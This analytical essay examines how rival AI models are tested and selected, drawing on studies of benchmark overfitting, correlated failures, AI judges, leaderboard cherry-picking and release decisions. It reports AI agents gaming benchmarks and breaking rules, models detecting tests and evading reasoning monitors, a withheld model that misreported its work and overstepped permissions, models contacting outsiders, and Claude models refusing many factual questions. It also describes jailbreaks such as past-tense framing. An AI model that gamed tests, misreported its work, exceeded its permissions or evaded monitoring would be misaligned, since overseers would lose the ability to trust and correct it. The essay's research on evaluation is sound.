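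Teams may also submit repeatedly to get a better score. When Wen and colleagues let their agents submit as often as they liked, some trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept whichever scored best and built the next version from it. Limits on submissions helped only when they were very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Chen and colleagues caught 39 cheating attempts among 1,601 proposed methods, and 26 of them were reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

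Finally, the directors reward the highest score, which gives teams a reason to push against every rule in the standard. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten flaws in a larger model, GLM-4-32B. The rules excluded any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original did. The highest-scoring version, with 48 points, broke that rule. The winner scored 22 and met it with no margin.

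Directors could weaken this incentive by setting a pass mark and treating every model above it as equal. Chen and colleagues have some evidence that little would be lost. For each of two flaws, they took methods from different points in the ranking and tested the resulting models in simulated three-turn conversations. An AI judge rated the models from 1 to 10, with lower scores safer. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the ranking 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the middle method did slightly better than the winner, but the difference was within the margin of error. A method near the bottom made the model more deceptive than it was without training, so a very low pass mark would be a mistake. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they tried only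 four methods for each flaw.

### How much do teams overfit?

*Overfitting* means doing well on a particular test without doing correspondingly well on what the test is supposed to measure. Older research found less of it than people had feared. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports results on new test sets for two image collections that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Models did worse on the new images, but later models, which had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, lost less than earlier ones. The study attributes the drop to slightly harder images.

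*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared scores from more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Contestants saw their results on one part of the test data throughout, while the final ranking depended on another part that Kaggle used only once. The paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that the two sets of scores generally move together, although some competitions have large gaps.

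The results on safety tests look much worse. When Chen and colleagues scored a group of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which the agents had not worked on, the figures were 2 per cent and −12 per cent. The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. Three groups each worked on a different benchmark and improved on it, but their average change on the benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero.

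The older studies gave models new questions of the same kind, whereas Chen and colleagues gave them different kinds of question about the same flaw. A model can do well on the same kind of question and badly on other kinds. Performance on other kinds matters more to a selector, because users will make kinds of request that the test did not include. A project that relied on the older findings for reassurance would overlook this more important problem.

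Testing on several benchmarks helped a great deal. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks and gave a combined score of zero to any method that left even one benchmark unimproved. For all ten flaws, the top methods then beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents had never worked on, though the improvements were often partial. Broad tests seem to raise *r*, the share of reworked models that are genuinely repaired.

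This is good news for anyone who wants rival teams to fix known flaws, but the models were mostly small, each method had about 30 minutes of training, and public tests for the flaws already existed. A second AI system also checked the agents' code for rule-breaking before each run, and rival teams might resist such checks. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve against if a flaw is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it.

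Wen and colleagues advise trying methods on entirely new datasets, because the agents found shortcuts in their data even after they had removed every one they could think of. In the maths problems, the most common answer was often the right one. A separate set of harder problems did not expose this trick, because it worked there too. When the researchers applied two of the agents' methods for judging chat answers to maths and coding, one worked on both and the other failed on coding. When they tried one of the best methods on a much larger commercial model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

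This suggests that a project should write a different kind of test for each round. That is expensive and makes it hard to tell whether this year's models are safer than last year's. The directors could keep one old test for comparison and base the decision on the new one.

Even a test that no team has trained on can become less reliable. Researchers at Aether Research trained a small model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it whenever a detector suspected a cheat. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that this sometimes made other detectors that played no part in the training worse at telling cheating from honest work. The experiments were small and used one model, so they show that this can happen but not how often. Checking the other detectors several times during training would reveal the damage earlier, but a team that adjusts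 its training often enough in response to these checks is training on those detectors as well.

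## Do independently built systems fail together after passing the same test?

Independently built systems that pass the same test often fail together, far more than they would by chance, though the test is only part of the reason. Software engineers have worked on this question since 1978, when *N-version programming* first appeared. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and takes the majority's answer. Some systems have used just two versions. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its wing flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed.

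Extra versions help only if they rarely fail on the same input. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives the example of a system that runs three versions once a second, each of which gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail on the same run and outvote the third is about three in a trillion, or roughly one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the hourly figure could be anything from zero to about 1 per cent. Testing cannot establish the true figure when failures are this rare. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers with a single copy would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure.

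### Twenty-seven programs for one task

An experiment is possible at ordinary failure rates. In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, described how 27 students at two American universities each wrote the same program from one specification. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each got 15 worked examples for debugging. Every program then had to pass a test of 200 random cases.

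The programs passed the same kind of test, but Knight and Leveson gave each one its own 200 cases because they feared that a common set would filter out the faults the programs shared.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. They estimated that a million inputs represented about twenty years of use. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent.

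If the 27 programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would determine how often two or more failed on the same input. The chance that none fails is the product of their success rates. Subtracting that and the chance that exactly one fails from 1 gives the chance of a joint failure. For a million inputs, this gives 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

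The shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. About half of all faults appeared in more than one program. These shared faults appeared at both universities, and the student with the most experience of such systems made several of them.

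Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes unusual slips more easily than common misconceptions. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. The explanation based on testing is more worrying for a selector, because the flaws left after testing would be disproportionately the ones that rival teams share.

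Supporters of N-version programming objected that a better-run development process would have prevented most of the shared faults. But Les Hatton later partly repeated the experiment with a different program, and he did not find that the versions failed independently either.

### The same task with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and run code on their own. They used the 1986 specification, 23 language models in five agent systems, and three programming languages, for a total of 69 configurations. Each configuration wrote one program, and 48 of the programs passed the 200-case test.

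| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs that passed the 200-case test | 27 | 48 |
| Of those, programs that never failed on a million inputs | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

Of the 48 programs that passed the test, 21 were still faulty. The test also rejected 21 configurations, but 12 of those had produced no program and five had produced programs that crashed at once. Only four had produced programs that ran and gave a wrong answer, so the test caught four of the 25 faulty programs that ran.

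Changing the programming language or the agent system did little to vary the faults. Ron and colleagues counted 121 pairs of faulty programs that failed on identical sets of inputs. That number is possible only if 16 of the 21 faulty programs all failed on the same inputs and two others shared a different set of failures. The 16 included programs in all three languages. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 55 per cent failed on identical inputs, compared with 65 per cent of pairs from the same system. The choice of developer still made some difference, because none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the test ever failed.

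Most of the shared failures came from two of the 15 conditions, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are nearly in line, the first circle is much larger. For example, if two points are two units apart and the third is a tenth of a unit to the side of their midpoint, all three fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5.

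Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared faults to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. The circle fault looks more like a geometry mistake, since it is clear enough what it means for points to fit inside a circle. But two other conditions are ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and this misled programs written by a Gemini model. Shape of Code recounted the joint failures language by language and got slightly different totals from the paper, but also found far more than we would expect if the programs failed independently.

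### How did the faults get past the test?

The test, at 200 random cases, was too short to catch these faults reliably. Judging by the paper's totals, the 16 programs with identical failures failed on 419 inputs in a million. A program that fails that rarely passes 200 random cases 92 per cent of the time. Even the worst program, which failed on 10,469 inputs in a million, had a 12 per cent chance of passing. Catching the circle fault 95 per cent of the time would have taken about 7,100 cases.

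The experiment therefore does not show that passing a test makes programs more alike. The agents got no second attempt, so the test could only accept or reject what they had written, and it accepted almost every program with the circle fault. The programs were already alike because the task had misled many agents in the same way. Ron and colleagues do not say outright whether all the programs faced the same 200 test cases, but this would hardly have mattered for a fault so rarely triggered.

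Directors who had only the test results could not have told the 48 programs apart, and picking one at random would have given them a 44 per cent chance of deploying a faulty one. Running three programs and taking a majority vote would have been safer on average. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible trios and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The share that failed at least once fell from 44 to 32 per cent.

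Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. The average for the other 47 was already 173 before any voting. Voting helped much less with the shared fault. In any trio with at least two of the 16 similar programs, the majority is wrong whenever the fault appears. These 4,400 trios make up about four-fifths of the trios that ever failed.

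The result comes from one small program with a precise specification, and Ron and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to other software, such as long-running services. Both experiments also had a reference program that supplied a million correct answers, and a selector judging AI models has no such program.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

In 1985 David Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained how programs can fail together even if the teams writing them never communicate. Popov and Littlewood (2004) set out the argument in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* as follows.

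1. Some inputs are harder than others. Call the difficulty of an input, *d*, the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it.
2. Two teams work separately, so the chance that both programs fail on that input is *d* × *d*.
3. Users send many different inputs, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of *d*² over all of them.
4. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

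chance that both fail = (average *d*)² + variance of *d*

Independence would give only the first term. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it is positive.

Suppose half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 10 per cent of inputs and no program fails on the rest. The average program then fails on 5 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would fail together on 0.25 per cent of inputs, but they do so on 2.5 per cent, ten times as often. This is because if one program has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the other program's chance of failing is 50 per cent instead of 5.

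In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the argument to teams that a central authority requires to use different methods. An input can then be hard for method A and easy for method B. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and, unlike a variance, can be negative. In the example, if a different 10 per cent of inputs are hard for method B, the two programs never fail together. If half of B's hard inputs are also hard for A, they fail together on 1.25 per cent of inputs, which is five times the rate that independence predicts but half the rate for two teams using the same method.

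This is the best theoretical case for rival teams with different methods. It depends on the methods failing in different places, which a director can't assume just because the methods have different names. Ron and colleagues' agents differed in developer, model and programming language, and many still made the same mistake about circles. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the research on N-version programming in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). They concluded that the method can be expected to give some gain over a single version, but that researchers disagree about how much.

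### What a shared test adds

Eckhardt and Lee's argument concerns finished programs. Popov and Littlewood asked what happens if the teams test their programs and repair the faults they find. They first assumed that the teams notice every failure that occurs in testing, and that every repair works and adds no new fault. After repairs, two programs tested on separate sets of cases still fail independently on any given input, but two tested on the same set generally do not, because a set that misses a fault misses it in both programs.

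Their formula has the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's. For a given input, let *q* be the chance that a program still fails after testing and repair. *q* depends on which set of test cases the testers happened to use.

- With separate tests, the chance that both programs fail is (average *q*)².
- With one shared test, it is (average *q*)² + variance of *q*.

In the most extreme case, half of the possible test sets lead to the fault being repaired in every program, and the other half in none. A program then fails on the input with probability 0.5. With separate tests, both programs fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With a shared test, either both are repaired or neither is, so both fail with probability 0.5. Popov and Littlewood don't claim that such a large difference is likely. If *q*, the probability that a program fails after testing with a given set, were 0.4 for half of the possible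 sets and 0.6 for the rest, the probability of a joint failure would rise only from 0.25 to 0.26.

In this example, each program fails with probability 0.5 whether the test is shared or separate. A project that deploys one winner therefore runs the same risk either way, provided its directors can't tell which program has the fault. If somebody later finds a way to tell, separate tests make it more likely that the project has a sound program to switch to. With separate tests, at least one of two programs is sound with probability 0.75, and at least one of four with probability 0.94. With a shared test, the probability is 0.5 for any number of programs.

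Even so, one longer shared test may be better than two short separate ones. Suppose the project merges the two sets and tests both programs on all the cases. In the extreme example, the fault survives only if both halves of the merged set miss it, which has a probability of 0.25. The programs fail together as often as they would with separate tests, but each program's own failure rate is halved. In less extreme cases, joint failures also become rarer, because each program faces more cases in addition to its original ones, and in this model extra testing can't do any harm.

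Popov and Littlewood conclude that every program should face all the test cases if they are expensive to write but cheap to run, and that each program should get a different set if they are cheap to write but expensive to run. A month-long trial of an AI model is expensive to run, which favours different trials for different candidates. But directors need comparable scores to pick a winner, so they have reason to give every candidate the same trial.

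The advice to merge tests also depends on the repairs working, which is doubtful if teams train their models to pass the tests. The directors would then want to hold some tests back, but Popov and Littlewood's model does not include any benefit from doing so.

Their paper also covers testing programs against each other. The testers run two versions on the same input and compare the answers, so nobody needs to know the right answer. This finds every fault that only one version has, but if both give the same wrong answer, the testers miss it. In the worst case, the individual programs improve while the chance that both fail together stays the same. A project that used its rival models to find each other's mistakes could have the same problem.

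Instructions can have the same effect as a shared test. When the director clarifies an ambiguous rule for every team, the clarification repairs the same fault in every program, but a wrong clarification gives them all the same new fault.

### Does testing leave the shared faults behind?

Knight and Leveson suspected that the faults left after testing are mostly the shared ones. Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, examined this with a model based on a list of mistakes that any team might make, each with its own probability. Two teams make mistakes from the list independently, and testing then removes the same fraction of faults from each program. Whether the remaining faults are mostly shared depends on the order in which testing removes faults.

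If both teams' tests remove faults in the same order, and that order has nothing to do with how common a fault is, the shared proportion stays about the same. Suppose 10 per cent of each program's faults are shared and testing removes nine faults out of ten. About 10 per cent of the remaining faults are still shared. If each team's tests instead remove faults at random, only about 1 per cent of the remaining faults are shared.

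The outcome is worse if the tests remove rare mistakes first. The surviving faults are then the ones that teams are most likely to make, and the shared proportion can rise towards the probability of the most common mistake. Bishop found little sign of this in the 1986 programs. How often a fault occurred among them had little relation to how often it caused a failure, which he used to measure how easily a test would find it. He warns that the evidence is limited and asks for more studies.

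Bishop also shows why shared faults matter more as programs improve. When programs are poor, most joint failures are coincidences, and a pair does nearly as well as independence predicts. As programs get better, coincidences become rare and shared faults account for nearly all the joint failures. If 1 per cent of faults are shared, a pair can never be more than about 100 times as reliable as a single program. In a large collection of programs from a programming contest, the gain from pairing levelled off at around 100 times.

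### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

The candidates in a consolidated project would be AI models, and the nearest evidence about them comes from multiple-choice exams. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 42 per cent on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 13 per cent. On the second it was 60 per cent, where random choice would give 33 per cent.

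Two models from the same company agreed on their mistakes more often, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. On the second leaderboard, agreement also rose by about 5 points for each standard deviation of extra accuracy, and two accurate models had especially similar errors even if different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The teams in a frontier project would all be trying to build very capable models, so on this evidence their candidates would tend to share more mistakes than weaker models do.

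Part of the agreement comes from the questions. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they chose at random. Eckhardt and Lee made a similar point about hard inputs.

Sometimes models agree on a "wrong" answer because the exam has errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds (2024)* looked at 37 models on an exam of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. On those six questions, a selector using the exam would have marked models down for correct answers and given the point to any model that shared the examiner's mistake.

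*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* reports a similar result on a more recent exam. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote cannot show which one.

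This result doesn't necessarily contradict Ron and colleagues' finding that votes help, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ron and colleagues compared trios with the average program, while the Colombian study compared its vote with the best model. In the programming experiment too, 27 single programs never failed, so no vote could have beaten them. Voting is attractive when a selector can't tell which candidate is best, but a selector who can tell should pick that candidate, whatever it costs to run several.

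Similar models could also shut people out of jobs. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm uses a language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, so this figure reflects both shared errors and shared good judgement.

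### AI judges that favour models like themselves

A project with many candidates and thousands of test answers would probably use AI models to mark some of the answers. If one of these models makes the same mistakes as a candidate, it will mark them as correct, so the selector will miss the flaw and the candidate's score will be too high.

Goel and colleagues measured this with nine judges and 39 models. Each model answered 8,707 hard questions in its own words, and each judge marked the answers right or wrong without seeing the official solutions. Goel and colleagues also gave the models the questions in multiple-choice form, with a known answer key, and used the results to measure how similar each model was to each judge.

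Two models can agree merely because both are usually right. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, they will both be right on 81 per cent of the questions even if they have nothing else in common. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A similarity of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is complete agreement.

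The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was deserved, because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. After Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, the correlation was still substantial, at between 0.35 and 0.65 for each judge. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51 per cent against Qwen2.5-7B's 41 per cent.

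Stopping a model from judging itself isn't enough. The directors might choose last year's model as the judge because it belongs to no current team. But if team A built its candidate from last year's model and team B started from scratch, the judge would probably favour A.

Kim and colleagues also found that a judge overrates models that are less accurate than itself, because it accepts the mistakes it shares with them. It underrates more accurate models, because it can't recognise a right answer to a question it would get wrong. As a judge, last year's model would therefore underrate this year's candidates on the questions where they had improved.

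Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against questions with known answers. Directors could then correct the marks before comparing candidates. This is straightforward for exam questions, but there are no known answers to check against for a flaw that nobody has thought to test for.

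## What have AI developers' release tests missed?

Release tests have missed a fault that users noticed within days, and they have also prevented the release of at least one model. Developers rarely explain release decisions in public, so there are few cases to study. OpenAI has described one in unusual detail.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of its AI models, in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how the model got through the company's release tests.

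OpenAI itself chose the model, using four kinds of check. The first was a large set of scored questions on maths, coding, chat and personality. The second was what the company calls "vibe checks", in which experienced model designers talked to the model. The third was safety testing. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while those for deception and made-up facts mainly tracked progress. The last was an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the new version.

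The new version generally did well on the scored questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version. It now calls that the wrong decision and says the testers had picked up on a "blind spot" in its other measures.

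Some of the selector's own people had sensed the fault, but their view got too little weight in the decision to launch. OpenAI later promised a sycophancy test, which deals with this fault but not with others that show up only as a tester's unease. It also made a broader promise, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch on qualitative evidence, even when the A/B results are good. That promise is harder to keep, because somebody has to act on a hunch and hold back a product that customers like.

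In the A/B test, two versions competed for users' approval and the worse one won. OpenAI had also trained the new version on a signal drawn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test counted the same kind of rating, so OpenAI had trained the model partly on the measure it later used to judge it. Users may have liked the update for reasons other than flattery, since it was also meant to bring fresher data and better use of memory.

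OpenAI had tested each change separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A project with rival teams could have the same problem if its directors merged the best features of several candidates. They would need to test the merged model as a new one, because results from the separate candidates would be weak evidence of how it behaves.

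Users played a large part in finding the fault, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes the withdrawal as a response to their complaints. OpenAI watched early use for two days and decided by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode was short because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations and OpenAI still had the old model. A flaw that appears only in the third week of a job would have taken longer to find.

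### Picking the best of many private attempts

A developer can also get a good result by testing many variants of a model. Chatbot Arena, the voting site also known as LMArena, ranks models from many developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that the site let a few developers test several unpublished variants and withhold the scores they did not want. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. Because developers chose which scores to publish, the published scores were too high on average.

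This is the optimizer's curse. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a typical error of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant's rating is about 20 points too high. A rival that submits one model gets no such boost, so on average it would be rated lower even if its model were 15 points better. Fresh votes would remove this luck, but not anything the variants have learned about pleasing voters. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, which would help their models learn what its voters like.

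Here the developers chose which variant to publish, and the voters supplied the standard. Outside researchers found the problem by studying the site's records. Directors of a four-team project could avoid it more easily than Chatbot Arena could, since they could require every team to declare each version it had scored. Without this rule, a team that tested 27 versions and reported one would look the same as a team that tested only one.

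### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only in tests must be able to tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

Models were already good at recognising tests in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* cites work by Needham and colleagues, who showed nine leading models 1,000 records of conversations and computer tasks and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test 20 per cent of the time early in its training and 80 per cent later. These percentages are a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

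*EvalDetectBench* repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 models and 746 records, 413 of them from tests. It found that a question that draws out one model's suspicions can barely work on another, so it used up to five questions chosen to suit each model. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

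These figures probably overstate what a model would notice unprompted, since the researchers asked each one directly and showed it a finished record. The real conversations came from public sources, which may differ from a company's ordinary traffic. Style also affected the ratings. All the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other models, and differences between the models that wrote the real conversations accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in their ratings.

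A model does not need to recognise every test to exploit this ability. Suppose it scores each session on how much it seems like a test, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, with a lower average in real use than in tests. An AUROC of 0.89 puts the two averages 1.73 standard deviations apart. Suppose also that the model misbehaves only when the score is below a cutoff. If 1 per cent of tests fall below that cutoff, so do 28 per cent of real sessions.

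| AUROC | Real sessions with misbehaviour, if the model fails 1 test in 100 | Real sessions with misbehaviour, if the model fails 1 test in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.83 | 16% | 4% |
| 0.89 | 28% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |

The table describes a worst case, a calculating model. *EvalDetectBench* measures whether models can recognise a test but not whether they act on that recognition, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

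More tests of the same kind may not help the directors. If sessions were independent, 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a model that fails one in 100. But the model may recognise tests by something they have in common, such as an invented company with unusually tidy files. It would then pass every session, and 3,000 sessions would reveal no more than 300. Using rival teams is unlikely to solve this, because candidates trained on much the same text would probably learn the same signs. The candidates would also be the newest models, which on these figures are the best at noticing tests.

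One remedy is to build tests from real use. Researchers at OpenAI suggested taking a real conversation and replacing the model's last reply with one from the new model. *EvalDetectBench* found that the original model's style still affected the ratings after researchers had replaced up to nine messages. The best source would be real conversations with the new model or its close relatives, but an unreleased model has few or none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment on the company's own coding traffic. A consolidated project could do the same with each team's internal work, if the teams used their own candidate models for it.

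The problem does not seem to be shrinking. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model. According to the card, as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its September predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

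### Two developers test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's models, with some external safety filters relaxed, and published the results in August. The models were already on sale, so no release depended on the outcome.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. One Claude model played the user in long invented scenarios, and another scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was scoring. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, when their standing instructions encouraged them to comply. In most cases a direct request was enough. OpenAI's o3, which reasons in writing before it answers, did as well as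 Anthropic's own models or better on most of these tests. AI judges tend to favour models like themselves, so o3's results are some reassurance about the Claude judge.

Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy. In the worst cases, a model would first suggest that a user with apparent delusions seek help, then start encouraging the delusions a few turns later. A test that stopped at the first answer would have missed this. Even o3 failed in one conversation where its instructions stressed empathy. It went along with a simulated cancer patient whose suspicion of an oncologist grew into claims of an elaborate murder conspiracy.

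OpenAI (2025) reported its side separately. On tests of factual accuracy without web access, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, so they made few false statements but also gave few useful answers. They were most vulnerable to jailbreaks that put a harmful request in the past tense. When asked which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past, both gave a list, while o3 resisted. OpenAI also put the models through 13 simulated jobs that tempted them to cheat or lie, 100 times each. Sonnet 4 and o3 cheated or lied least often. Opus 4 did worse with its written reasoning switched on than off.

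Outsiders cannot easily tell how much OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests had missed, because much of that testing is unpublished and neither company names a serious flaw that the other had demonstrably overlooked. OpenAI says that Anthropic's findings about misuse and sycophancy generally matched problems it was already working on. It counts whistleblowing and odd spiritual talk among the less conventional subjects that Anthropic's tests added. Whistleblowing is the clearest example of one developer's test covering something new. Anthropic first reported it in its own Claude 4 models, then found that OpenAI's models also occasionally contacted outsiders about apparent wrongdoing. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 was running a city's water supply and emailed reporters about unfair rationing. Bowman and colleagues say that OpenAI's results taught them about limitations in their own models, but do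 not say which.

The exercise gave clearer evidence about the tests. Each company had built its tests around its own models, which put the other company's models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's automated grader often marked a polite or indirect refusal as a failure to refuse, and Claude models refuse that way more often. After reading the answers themselves, OpenAI's staff concluded that the grader caused most of the gap between Claude and their own reasoning models on one jailbreak test. Anthropic's set-up made models use tools by writing plain-text commands in a format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of all conversations.

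A test can also be biased against the model of the team that wrote it. In one of OpenAI's tests, users try to talk a model out of its instructions with attacks that people had discovered against OpenAI's own models. The Claude models did better than OpenAI's, as one would expect, because nobody had searched for the attacks that work on Claude. Directors who let each team write some of the tests would need to allow for both effects, since a team's tools may favor its own model, but a team that has searched in good faith for its model's weaknesses can end up writing the test on which that model does worst.

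Some tests designed around one company's models also worked on another's. Anthropic designed a set of scenarios around Claude's known faults, including one that tempts a model to blackmail someone, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also sometimes took the harmful actions. The 13 simulated jobs were built to trip up OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, but on average the two companies' models performed almost the same. This fits the evidence that models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes.

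### A model that its developer's tests stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*), which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not identify publicly.

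This is evidence against the view that a developer judging its own models will always find a reason to release. OpenAI applied its own standard and gave up a planned launch on the eve of its annual developer conference. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to choose between persistence and staying within bounds. A contest might have rewarded this fault, because a persistent model would probably finish more of the tasks in a capability test, and directors who chose by such scores might have preferred it.

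OpenAI's explanations have varied a little. Jain had stressed the model's overstepping and poor reporting. In October Tom Duff Gordon, one of OpenAI's policy executives, told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. OpenAI's tests could measure all of these faults, so the case gives no evidence about faults the tests could not measure.

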